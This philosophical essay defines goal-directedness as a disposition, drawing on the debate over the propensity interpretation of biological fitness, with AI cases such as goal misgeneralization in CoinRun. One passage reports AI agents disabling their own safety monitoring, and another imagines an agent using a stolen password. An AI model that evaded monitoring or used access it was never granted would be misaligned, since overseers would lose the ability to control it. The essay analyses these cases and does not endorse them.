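# Defining Goal-Directedness as a Disposition, in the Light of the Debate over Biological Fitness

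## What does it mean to call a goal a disposition, and why compare it with fitness?

Goal-directedness is the property of behaving in ways that tend towards a particular outcome. A hunting falcon has it, and engineers and philosophers also ascribe it to thermostats, guided missiles and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many definitions treat it as a disposition, so that a system has a goal if it would tend to bring about some outcome across a range of circumstances, whether or not it ever succeeds. One leading account of biological fitness also treats it as a disposition, namely an organism's tendency to survive and reproduce in an environment, whether or not it leaves offspring. Since the 1970s, philosophers of biology have argued over questions about fitness that also arise for goals. They disagree about whether fitness, understood this way, explains anything, which number should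 measure it, and whether it causes evolutionary change or only summarises it.

### Dispositions and propensities

A disposition is a property of tending to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, so a drinking glass that stands in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks is still fragile. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, uses a glass to distinguish the disposition, fragility, from its manifestation, shattering, and from the condition that triggers it, a blow. The glass also has some underlying structure because of which a blow would shatter it, which philosophers call the causal basis. An early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* gives an irregular atomic structure as the causal basis of a glass vase's fragility.

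Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023), in *Dispositions and Powers*, show why a disposition can't be defined by what actually happens. Suppose "fragile" meant only that the object breaks if anything actually stresses it. An iron pot that nothing ever stresses meets this condition trivially, so it would count as just as fragile as a porcelain vase. Philosophers usually respond by using a counterfactual conditional, a statement about what would happen. For example, the vase would break if someone struck it, and the pot would not. This definition also has counterexamples, which arise again when philosophers apply it to goals.

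We should also distinguish a disposition from its causal basis, because different structures can support the same disposition. Opioids make people drowsy, as Friend and Kimpton-Nye point out, and so do other substances. So someone can know that a thing has a disposition without knowing anything about its basis. For example, people knew to handle glass with care long before anyone had a theory of atoms.

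Everyday disposition words are also vaguer than they look. Striking triggers fragility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises the question of whether twisting or shaking does, and whether a house of cards manifests fragility when it collapses. Philosophers therefore often replace the everyday word with a phrase that states the outcome and the circumstances, such as "disposed to break when struck". "It wants the coin" is at least as vague as "it is fragile", and anyone who defines a goal as a disposition has to specify both as well.

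A propensity is a disposition that manifests only with a certain probability. A fair coin, for example, has a propensity of one half to land heads when tossed. A few tosses are poor evidence of this, since three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Over 300 tosses, the number of heads falls between 132 and 168 more than 95% of the time. The frequency in a short record can therefore differ a good deal from the propensity, and only a long record under steady conditions gives a close estimate of it.

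People who evaluate AI systems have recently begun to use the word "propensity" in a slightly wider sense. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts a capability, which is what a system can do, with a propensity, which is what it tends to do. The usage also appears in regulation. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, AI providers are expected under the European Union's code of practice to examine their models' propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as sources of risk alongside capabilities.

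Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the idea into a measurement. In one example, a system chooses between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so an overly cautious system picks the first, a reckless one picks the third, and only a system in between picks the second, which is the best. Their model places each system on a scale of risk aversion and gives each question a range of positions that lead to the right answer. The positions they estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. This is some evidence that an AI system's tendencies can be stable enough to carry over to new cases, though the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one end of the scale or the other. On existing benchmarks, the gain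 in prediction that they report involved one propensity, the readiness to answer without the necessary information, and tests where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying passage.

### Goal-directedness in a falcon, a thermostat and an AI agent

A taste for risk is a tendency but hardly a goal. On an account that philosophers of science developed from the 1940s onwards, goal-directedness adds a pattern of behaviour with two marks, which Tugby (2024) sets out in *The property of goal-directedness*. Plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence is compensating for disturbances so as to stay on course. A falcon shows plasticity when it makes its way towards nearby prey from anywhere in a grassy field. It shows persistence when it adjusts its flight because the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way.

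A thermostat also fits this description. It brings the room to 20°C whether the evening began cold or mild, and it runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. Hardly anyone thinks a thermostat wants a warm room, but it qualifies because the definition deliberately concerns only the pattern of behaviour, whatever explains it. The definition also leaves aside the maker's intentions. Tugby cites a remark by two founders of cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people even though its designer didn't intend this.

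*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent, a system that chooses actions one after another in some environment. The agent was a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which received a small maze as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The team reflected, rotated and transposed the mazes, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to performance, which is roughly what one would expect from plasticity, but performance fell as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. In another version, the team put a key in a maze that had no door. The agent picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards it. So even in a toy setting, "its goal is the goal square" is a good but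 imperfect description of the agent's behaviour.

A goal is easier to find in other agents, because somebody has written it down. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party. This aim went into the character's planning module together with a summary of its memories. The character then held a long series of conversations, which little besides the aim unified, and a party gradually took shape.

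A definition matters for AI because people want to predict what a system will do in situations nobody has seen it in. The standard illustration comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used rewards to train an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

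Throughout training, "it gets the coin" and "it gets to the right-hand end" described the same runs. The two descriptions differ only in what they imply about levels the agent had not met, just as the vase and the pot differ only in what would happen if they were struck. Even perfect success in training could not show which disposition the agent had. The test also left open a third possibility, that the agent was heading for a tall wall, which would explain much of the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments before they could favour "move right" over "move to wall". When they placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, so the range of circumstances in training helped to determine which disposition it acquired.

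Dispositional definitions meet this need because they cover unseen cases by definition. One condition of agency in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is that a system keeps pursuing coherent goals across many kinds of environment, adapting its behavior to each. The paper also notes a rival approach, on which agency depends on having the right internal representations. The choice between these approaches may come to matter in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that checks whether a system keeps a stable goal when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. Each level on the test serves as a threshold for how strictly to manage the system's risks.

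### Fitness

In the standard account, evolution by natural selection needs variation among organisms, inheritance of the variants, and differences in fitness. Roughly, an organism's fitness is how well equipped it is to survive and reproduce where it lives. It has at least two components, the chance of surviving to maturity and the capacity to produce offspring afterwards.

The simplest way to measure fitness is to count an organism's offspring. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, call this number realized fitness. They grant that it is simple and easy to measure, but reject it as a definition of fitness. First, an animal's fitness would only ever increase, with each birth, and a healthy animal that has not yet bred would have a fitness of zero. More seriously, biologists want to say that some organisms leave more offspring because they are fitter, and if fitness is just the number of offspring,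 that statement is empty (the tautology problem).

Defining fitness as a count of offspring also fails to separate fitness from luck. Suppose two cuttings from the same plant grow side by side in the same soil. A deer eats one before it flowers, and the other sets two hundred seeds. By the count, the second plant is far fitter, although nothing about the plants or their surroundings favored it and the deer ate the other by chance. Biologists call change that results from such accidents genetic drift and contrast it with selection. Ramsey and Pence point out that anyone who equates fitness with the outcome cannot draw this contrast.

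The propensity interpretation, which philosophers of biology proposed in the late 1970s, treats fitness as an organism's probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce in an environment. An organism has a probability of leaving each possible number of offspring, perhaps 0.2 for none, 0.1 for one, 0.4 for two and 0.3 for three, which gives an average of 1.8. On average, one in five such organisms will leave no offspring, despite being exactly as fit as the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* compares fitness with being magnetic or fragile, which things can be without ever attracting a filing or breaking. The view has determined opponents, and even its supporters disagree about whether the average is the right measure of fitness.

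Unlike the fragility of a glass, whose basis seems to lie in the glass itself, an organism's fitness has its basis in the relation between the organism's traits and its surroundings. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but is a burden in a desert.

### The two concepts side by side

The parts of a disposition line up across the cases as follows.

| Part of the disposition | Fragility | Fitness | Goal-directedness |
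|---|---|---|---|
| What has it | Glass | Organism | AI system |
| Manifestation | Shattering | Offspring | Attained outcome |
| Circumstances | A blow | Habitat | Deployment setting |
| Record so far | Breakages, if any | Actual offspring | Observed success |
| Causal basis | Atomic structure | Physical traits | Internal mechanism |

A deployment setting is the situation in which people use an AI system. In the last two columns, the CoinRun agent's training record corresponds to a count of offspring. It misleads for a related reason, because both are records of what happened in the circumstances that came up.

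The comparison with fitness is imperfect. A biologist measuring fitness knows in advance to look for survival and reproduction, but researchers studying an AI system often don't know which outcome it is directed at, as the example of the coin and the wall showed. Goal-directedness also usually requires persistence, whereas a plant can be very fit while compensating for very little. AI systems are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times. To estimate an organism's propensity, a biologist would need many near-identical organisms in near-identical environments, which Ramsey and Pence think is rarely possible.

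AI researchers already use another comparison with evolution, which is easy to confuse with this one. Langosco and colleagues observe that natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet the humans it produced care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. In that analogy, fitness stands for the training objective, and human desires stand for whatever the trained system comes to pursue. In the table, fitness corresponds to goal-directedness itself, because both are dispositions that people ascribe from limited evidence and then use to explain what happens.

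Parts of this second comparison have been made before. In *Functions* (1987), Bigelow and Pargetter extended the propensity idea from fitness to biological functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) classes their account as forward-looking and argues against it. Functions are closely related to goals. On one view that Tugby describes, shivering has its function because it contributes to the body's goal of staying at 37°C. Tugby himself compares goal-directedness with dispositions in general, and argues that earlier writers had overlooked the parallel difficulties they raise. His examples are cats, falcons and live wires, and he does not use the dispute over fitness in his argument.

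## How did the propensity view answer the charge that "survival of the fittest" is a tautology?

Herbert Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. Darwin adopted it in later editions of *On the Origin of Species*, calling it "more accurate" than his own term, natural selection, as the Nature Institute's *Dogma and Doubt* records. Critics could call the phrase a tautology, because if we can tell which organisms are fittest only by seeing which ones survive, "the fittest survive" seems to mean only "the survivors survive". Biologists have often encouraged this reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* cites C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes [eggs and sperm] to the next generation".

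*Much Ado About ‘N’othing*, a forthcoming article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, states the tautology problem as a short argument, which comes to this:

1. Differences in fitness cause, and so explain, differences in reproductive success.
2. An organism's fitness is its reproductive success.
3. Nothing causes or explains itself.

These statements can't all be true. If fitness causes reproductive success and also is reproductive success, then reproductive success causes itself. Since the theory of natural selection depends on the first statement, anyone who accepts the other two has to give up the theory, at least as an explanation.

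Strictly speaking, this is a charge of circular explanation, whereas a tautology is a sentence that is true whatever the facts are, so no observation could count against it. Critics have tended to treat the two complaints as one, but they need separate answers, and the propensity view answers the charge of circularity much better than the charge of tautology.

### Who made the charge

Ramsey and Pence trace the charge back to 1879, when the novelist Samuel Butler made it in a book on evolution. Its most influential advocate was Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?* (Sonleitner 1986) collects his remarks on the subject. Popper described survival of the fittest as "almost a tautology", and in his autobiography of the 1970s he concluded that Darwinism was "not a testable scientific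 theory, but a metaphysical research programme", meaning a framework for building testable theories. He was referring only to natural selection, and he thought the common ancestry of living things was well tested.

The charge reached a wider public in 1976, when the journalist Tom Bethell made it in *Harper's Magazine* and the ecologist Robert Henry Peters made it in *The American Naturalist*. Creationists used it too. In 1981 Duane Gish cited Popper in support of the view that evolution was no more scientific than creation, though Popper had announced a "recantation" in 1978. Popper wrote then that natural selection could be formulated so that it was far from tautological, and that in this form it was testable and seemed to have exceptions. However, *Popper's Shifting Appraisal of Evolutionary Theory* (2017) argues that, whatever he thought himself, he never changed his mind about the substance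 of his original claim.

Sonleitner replied to Popper that "survival of the fittest" is a poor name for natural selection, not a definition of it. This is a fair point about the slogan, but it doesn't answer the argument above, because biologists who never use the slogan still explain reproductive success by fitness and so still need to say what fitness is.

The ecological view defines fitness without mentioning reproduction. On this view, one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the "design problems" of its environment more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, however, nobody knows how to count these problems or measure how completely an organism has solved them. The natural explanation of what makes something a design problem is also that solving it helps an organism leave descendants, which brings reproduction back into the definition. Biologists therefore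 seemed to have to choose between a definition they could measure, which made the theory trivial, and one that kept the theory's content but gave them nothing to measure.

### The definitions of 1978 and 1979

Robert Brandon (1978) and Susan Mills and John Beatty (1979) rejected the premise that fitness is reproductive success and replaced it with the propensity interpretation. Mills and Beatty defined the fitness of an individual organism in a given environment as the expected number of descendants it will leave there. The fitness of a type, such as all the dark moths in a population, is the average fitness of its members. Brandon called the propensity "adaptedness" and kept the word "fitness" for actual success, but the idea was much the same.

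Mills and Beatty supported the definition with a case introduced by the philosopher Michael Scriven in 1959. Identical twins are standing together in a forest when lightning kills one of them. The other later has children. As with the two cuttings and the deer, counting offspring makes the survivor much fitter, while on the propensity view the twins were equally fit and one was unlucky.

The word "expected" has a purely mathematical meaning here, as an example from *Much Ado About ‘N’othing* makes clear. Suppose a wildebeest has a probability of 0.3 of leaving no offspring, 0.2 of leaving one, 0.3 of leaving two and 0.2 of leaving three. To get the expected number, multiply each possible number of offspring by its probability and add up the results:

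(0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.4

No wildebeest has 1.4 calves, but the average across a large herd will probably be close to that number. If a thousand wildebeest all have these probabilities, and one animal's fate doesn't affect another's, they will almost certainly leave between 1,300 and 1,500 calves in total.

If Scriven's twins were two wildebeest with these same probabilities, they would leave the same number of offspring only 26 per cent of the time (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.26). In the other 74 per cent of cases, one would leave more than the other, although they are equally fit. Unequal success between equals is therefore the usual result, and it doesn't require an event as rare as a lightning strike.

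Not everyone accepts what Mills and Beatty concluded from the twins. Byerly (1986), in *Fitness As a Function*, pointed out that if the twins have the same genes, something in their surroundings must have differed. Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, argues that evolutionary theory doesn't imply that the twins are equally fit or that they aren't, because it is fundamentally about the fitness of traits. This weakens the twins as evidence about individuals, but the distinction they illustrate also applies to traits. In a small population, a trait can spread because its few bearers were lucky, so a trait's fitness can't be the same thing as its actual success.

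### Why the circle disappears

Mills and Beatty compared fitness with solubility. A grain of salt in a dry jar is soluble, but it dissolves only if someone puts it in water. Being soluble is therefore different from dissolving, and we have to observe a soluble thing to find out whether it is dissolving. In the same way, being fit is different from having many calves, so the claim that a wildebeest's fitness helps to cause it to have many calves no longer implies that something causes itself.

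The difference between a disposition and its manifestation removes the circularity, with or without chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry attributes the solution partly to probability, on the ground that a propensity doesn't determine how many offspring an organism will leave. Byerly denied that chance had much to do with it, since the basic problem would remain if an organism's genes and environment fixed its number of offspring exactly. He seems to be right that chance is irrelevant, because a glass that is certain to shatter when struck is still fragile before anyone strikes it, and its fragility is still different from its shattering.

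### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep. His examiners are delighted. The joke is that his answer isn't circular in the strict sense, since a power of causing sleep is not itself sleep, and yet it hardly explains anything. Byerly pressed essentially this objection against the propensity view. A propensity to dissolve, he wrote, "hardly explains dissolving in any interesting sense", and at best points towards an explanation. (People who explain what an AI system does by its goals can expect the same complaint.)

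The candidate's answer does have a little content. It implies that the opium had something to do with the sleep, and that the patient wasn't simply tired. Likewise, the claim that dark moths spread because they were fitter implies that they didn't spread by luck. The claim can be false, and biologists often want to know whether it is.

But population counts may not show whether an estimate of fitness is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a case in which earlier counts put the fitness of two types in the ratio 7 to 3, and then in one generation the types leave equal numbers of offspring. The ratio may have been right and the equal result due to luck, or the ratio may have been wrong all along. The earlier counts don't settle which, because luck may have produced them too. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as a record grows longer, but only if conditions stay steady,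 which they rarely do in wild populations.

The better evidence comes from the causal basis of the propensity. A biologist who suspects that dark moths do well on soot-covered trees because birds overlook them can put dark and pale moths on the trunks and count how many of each the birds eat. If the birds eat mostly pale moths, the biologist has a reason to think the dark ones are fitter that doesn't depend on how many descendants they actually left. A good explanation would also include colour and predation, just as a modern pharmacologist's would include what opium does to the brain.

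In *Fitness and Explanation*, Cooper (1988) imagined a rare variant that has a propensity to spread through a whole population but dies out instead. The propensity plainly didn't cause the variant to die out, and it is hard to see how it could explain why it did. When a disposition does seem to cause what happens, Cooper argued, the causes that make up its basis are also the causes of the behaviour, so a disposition explains only as much as we understand about its basis. Most of the explanation in natural selection therefore has to come from specific ecological models, such as one of birds, moths and soot.

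This rescues the explanations, but Byerly thought they didn't need the propensity at all. He held that an organism's adaptive traits and its environment together explain the actual rate at which its genotype increases, and that this actual rate explains evolutionary change. On this account, a propensity between the traits and the rate of increase would add nothing to the explanation.

### Rosenberg's objection and the reply

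Alexander Rosenberg attacked the definition itself in *On the propensity definition of fitness* (1982) and developed his criticism over the next few years, partly with Mary Williams. His complaint, as Cooper reconstructs it, starts from the fact, accepted by everyone in the debate, that fitness supervenes on the traits of organisms and their environments. This means that two organisms can't differ in fitness unless they differ in their traits or environments. But organisms with nothing relevant in common can be equally fit. In Sober's example, a cockroach and a zebra might have the same fitness, but it would be surprising if that fitness had the same physical basis in both.

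The answer to the dormitive virtue objection seems to require that a propensity explain only through its basis. Rosenberg asked in what sense the cockroach and the zebra have the same property if they share nothing at that level. He concluded that "a propensity to reproduce" is a blank for biologists to fill in differently each time. Rosenberg and Williams wrote in 1986 that the propensity interpretation "does not provide a definition of fitness in any real sense". They wanted explanations to rest on laws of nature, and they saw no hope of finding manageable general laws about what makes organisms fit.

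In passages of *The Propensity Interpretation of 'Fitness'* that Cooper quotes, Brandon and Beatty (1984) conceded that the general theory is a schema whose empirical content lies in its particular applications. They denied that this made the explanations any less real. They argued that the connection between a disposition and the behaviour it produces is causal, so differences in fitness can explain differences in reproduction case by case. Beatty had already written in 1980 that these applications can be explanatory without being laws.

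The subtitle of their paper, "No Interpretation Is No Substitute", was aimed at a proposal Rosenberg had adopted from Williams, which was to leave fitness undefined within the theory, as a primitive term. "The fitter leave more descendants" could then be a law of nature instead of a consequence of a definition. Sober's objection seems decisive. Refusing to define a word doesn't guarantee that the sentences containing it are empirical, and we might still be able to know without any observation that the fit tend to outreproduce the less fit.

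Sober also drew the opposite conclusion from Rosenberg's starting point. He granted that the physical details of a single case of selection explain it just as well as fitness does. But sometimes we want to know what physically different cases have in common, and for that we need a property that cockroaches and zebras can share. This is also the best reply to Byerly, since it shows that the propensity can explain something no list of traits could. Other dispositions are useful in the same way. Glass, ice and dry biscuits break for different reasons, but "fragile" is still meaningful and helps us decide how to pack a box.

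Cooper thought the underlying disagreement between the two sides was about explanation. Rosenberg held that explaining an event meant bringing it under a law, while Brandon and Beatty allowed explanation without laws. Cooper noted that Brandon and Beatty had no worked-out theory of how such explanation was possible. Rosenberg later softened his position on the original charge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on fitness, he and Frédéric Bouchard grant that dispositions such as magnetism can explain, and they trace the charge of tautology to a mistaken demand about definitions. They are more concerned there about the difficulty of finding a single mathematical expression for the propensity, though they describe a formula that Pence and Ramsey published in 2013 as a promising candidate.

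### A harmless definition

None of this answers the complaint about testability. Philosophers of biology call the general claim the principle of natural selection. In Brandon's 1981 version, if one organism is better adapted than another to their shared environment, it will probably have greater reproductive success there. If "better adapted" means "has a higher expected number of offspring", the principle looks true by definition. Brandon accepted this, writing that the principle had "no biological empirical content" and was "simply an application of probability theory to a biological problem".

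The principle that the fitter organism will probably leave more offspring follows from probability theory when it concerns large numbers of organisms, but it can fail for a single pair. For example, one fish might have a one in ten chance of leaving twenty offspring and otherwise leave none, while a rival always leaves one. The first fish's expected number of offspring is two, twice its rival's, but nine times out of ten the rival leaves more. With a thousand fish of each kind, and each fish's luck independent of the others', the first kind is almost certain to leave more offspring in total.

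Some philosophers see nothing wrong with a tautology at the centre of a theory. *Tautology 6* (2009), a post on the blog *Evolving Thoughts*, accepts that the principle is a tautology and asks, "So what?" A coin illustrates the reply. "If a coin has a propensity of 0.7 to land heads, then in a long series it will probably land heads more often than tails" is a mathematical truth that no experiment could refute. But "This coin has a propensity of 0.7 to land heads" is a claim about the world, and a few hundred tosses could make it very hard to believe. On the semantic view of theories, the theory of natural selection likewise defines a kind of system, and a biologist then claims that some real population is a system of that kind. That claim can be wrong, because a trait might be drifting, or might be spreading only because it is genetically linked to another trait that selection favours.

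Brandon came to defend natural selection in much the same terms that Popper had used to criticise it. Popper had called it an untestable framework for testable theories, and Brandon defended it as the organising principle of a research programme.

Cooper found the semantic view "disconcertingly simple" and wondered how learning that the world fits a definition helps us understand anything. Byerly accused Brandon of changing the subject. Applied to two moths, the principle implies only that the one with the higher expected number of offspring will probably have more. The facts about colour and birds are causes of the difference in adaptedness rather than instances of it, and Byerly is right that they come from outside the principle. This is damaging only if the principle was supposed to supply them. The defenders can reply that the principle connects a claim about a propensity to the record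 we should expect if the claim is true, as probability theory does for the coin.

### What stayed unsettled

The propensity view treated fitness as a property that biologists could distinguish from an organism's record of survival and reproduction. *Probability in Biology* (Millstein 2016) still defends the view as a solution to the circularity, provided that heritable physical traits underlie the propensity.

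Distinguishing fitness from actual reproductive success doesn't settle how to measure fitness. Mills and Beatty had chosen the expected number of offspring almost without discussion, but that is only one way to summarize an organism's probabilities of leaving different numbers of offspring. Ten years later, Beatty and Susan Finsen (formerly Mills) "turn critics", as Sober puts it in *Two Faces of Fitness*. They asked why fitness should depend only on the next generation, and whether the spread of possible outcomes might matter as well as the average.

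## Can goal-directedness be defined by what a system would do?

Mills and Beatty could build a specific outcome into their definition because fitness always concerns offspring, but a definition of goal-directedness has to work for any outcome, from catching a mouse to keeping a room warm. One of the earliest modern attempts was an essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's efforts during the Second World War to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

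### Feedback, plasticity and persistence

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by the effects that an object and its surroundings have on each other, and deliberately ignored what was inside the object. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague, and relied partly on examples. They counted the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not that of a clock, because a clock's hands aren't heading for any final condition, even though its designer had a purpose.

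To be more precise, they turned to negative feedback, in which the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that drifts to the left of a ship receives a signal that turns it to the right. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way. The torpedo's present error is enough to steer it, so no future event has to cause a present one. People had distrusted teleology because purposes seemed to require that. But a snake may strike at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement, so they had to class the strike as purposeful but not teleological.

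Some philosophers who took up the idea wanted a definition that didn't depend on one mechanism. G. Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) instead described a pattern of behaviour with two parts, which Tugby defines exactly. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves the outcome from more than one starting position or by more than one causal path. It is persistent if it responds to disturbances within a certain range by making compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system didn't compensate. These definitions avoid words such as "aim" or "want", because the philosophers hoped to reduce talk of goals to talk of causes.

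Nagel's version is the most formal, and Tugby sets it out in full in *Teleology*. It concerns a system S, a state G, and the parts of S that affect whether S is in G. When S is in G, Nagel calls a change in one part a primary variation if it would take S out of G were the other parts to stay the same. S is "directively organised" towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change so that S stays in G or heads back to it. The definition can treat changes in the surroundings in the same way.

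Suppose a room at 20°C is losing 2 kilowatts of heat while the heater supplies 2 kilowatts. Someone opens a window, and the loss rises to 3 kilowatts. The room would cool if the heater's output stayed the same, but the thermostat runs the heater for longer and raises its average output to 3 kilowatts. If the heater can supply at most 5 kilowatts, the system can compensate for any loss up to that figure. Nagel held that a system is more goal-directed the wider the range of changes it can compensate for. By this measure, a 10-kilowatt heater would make the system more goal-directed.

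A marble in a bowl is a problem for the definition because it rolls back to the bottom wherever someone pushes it. Nagel ruled it out by requiring that the relevant parts be able to vary independently. A steam engine with a speed governor meets this requirement, because if someone disconnects the governor, its arms can be in any position whatever the engine's speed. Nobody can disconnect the marble's displacement from the force that returns it to the bottom, because the laws of motion fix both. Tugby is inclined to adopt a less strict requirement, and wonders why we shouldn't call the marble goal-directed, only much less so than a homing missile.

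### Goals that a system never reaches

These definitions concern what a system achieves, but a system can have a goal it never achieves. Rosenblueth and colleagues themselves gave the example of a machine that follows a moving light. If it responds too strongly to its own errors, it overshoots, turns back too far, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light altogether. They compared it with patients with a disease of the cerebellum. A patient who lifts a glass of water is obviously trying to drink, but the hand swings more and more widely, and the water spills before it reaches the mouth. Tugby adds the case of scientists who search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. No path leads to it from any starting point, and it can't send back a signal, so the search is neither plastic nor under feedback from its target.

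If we drop the requirement that the system succeeds, its behaviour may not show which goal it has. Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty in 1963 with the example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch fits a cat that is after a mouse, but also one that is after a bird. As Tugby points out, the problem goes beyond a lack of evidence. If having a goal is just behaving in a certain pattern, and the pattern fits several goals equally well, then nothing makes it true that the cat has one of them rather than another. The cat's intentions would settle which goal it has, but the definition was supposed to do without intentions.

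AI developers face the same difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. According to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought this might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent with a less benign aim might have done the same thing.

Defining a goal by what the system would do seems to solve both problems. The cat caught nothing, but it could still be after a mouse, because it would have chased and caught one if one had come out. Sommerhoff had already defined adaptation in terms of what would happen, and Andrew Woodfield observed in 1976 that the other definitions needed to do the same. Three years later, Mills and Beatty made a very similar change to the definition of fitness, replacing an organism's actual offspring with its expected offspring, so that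 Scriven's unlucky twin could be fit without having children.

Scheffler saw that this doesn't settle which goal the cat has, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if someone had put one down. A defender of the definition can add more conditionals. The cat would probably leave if someone blocked the mousehole, but it would keep crouching there if someone locked up the cream. OpenAI could likewise test whether its agents weaken the monitoring even when it doesn't interfere with their task. Tests like these can rule out some goals, but each relies on a statement of the form "if this happened, the system would do that", which can be true or false for reasons unrelated to the system's goals.

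### Finks

Philosophers have long tried to define dispositions with a single conditional. On the simple analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow through a conductor that touched it. On the corresponding analysis of goals, the cat is after a mouse if and only if it would catch, by persistent means, a mouse that came out of the hole. Tugby shows that the well-known counterexamples about wires, dishes and uranium have close counterparts for goals.

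A fink removes a disposition at the moment it would be triggered. In C. B. Martin's 1994 example, a live wire is attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. No current would flow if a conductor touched it, so the simple analysis wrongly implies that the wire isn't live. The device can also work in reverse, switching on the power to a dead wire at the moment of contact. Current would then flow if a conductor touched the wire, although the wire isn't live.

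In Tugby's goal version, the cat's owner would offer it salmon just as the mouse appeared. The cat prefers salmon, so it would lose interest in the mouse and not catch it. Even so, it was crouching there in order to catch a mouse. We can also reverse this example by imagining a cat that is dozing by the hole and would start to want a mouse only on seeing one.

Critics of Nagel had found such cases more than ten years before Martin. In 1981 Lowell Nissen described someone who has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock, and someone who has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle.

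David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Finks usually work by changing the object's causal basis for the disposition, so Lewis required that basis to stay in place. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives his full definition. In outline, something is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it received the stimulus and kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings.

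The repair works for the wire, because current would flow if the device did not change the wire's electrical state. It also works for the cat if the cat keeps the psychological and physical properties it had while crouching. We can't add "and the cat still has the goal of catching a mouse", because that would use the notion we are trying to define. Lewis avoids this circularity by requiring only that there be some such property, without saying which. His repair would be harder to apply to fitness, because we would have to hold the organism's surroundings fixed as well as its traits. Thick fur, for example, is an advantage only in the cold.

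### Antidotes and mimics

An antidote blocks the manifestation but leaves the disposition in place. Alexander Bird gave an example in a 1998 reply to Lewis. A pile of uranium above a certain mass is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction, but boron rods pushed into the pile absorb the radiation and prevent it. The rods don't change the uranium, so the pile keeps whatever property underlies its disposition. It receives the stimulus, but the reaction doesn't happen. Lewis's definition wrongly implies that the pile had no such disposition.

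In Tugby's version about goals, a bird of prey hunts where its prey casts unusual shadows. The shadows disorient the bird, so it fails to kill. Nothing about the bird has changed, and killing prey is still its goal.

The difference between finks and antidotes matters for safeguards on AI systems. Suppose an agent would use a stolen password if it found one. If its developers retrained it as soon as it found the password, so that it would no longer use it, the retraining would be a fink. If they left the agent unchanged and a firewall rejected the password, the firewall would be an antidote. Both safeguards keep the agent out, but the firewall leaves it disposed to use stolen passwords.

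A mimic makes an object behave as if it had a disposition that it lacks. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a distinctive noise when someone strikes it. A man nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. The dish would break if someone struck it, even if it kept all its intrinsic properties. Lewis replied that a fragile thing has to break by a direct and standard process. This rules out the dish, but now we need to know which processes are standard for fragile things.

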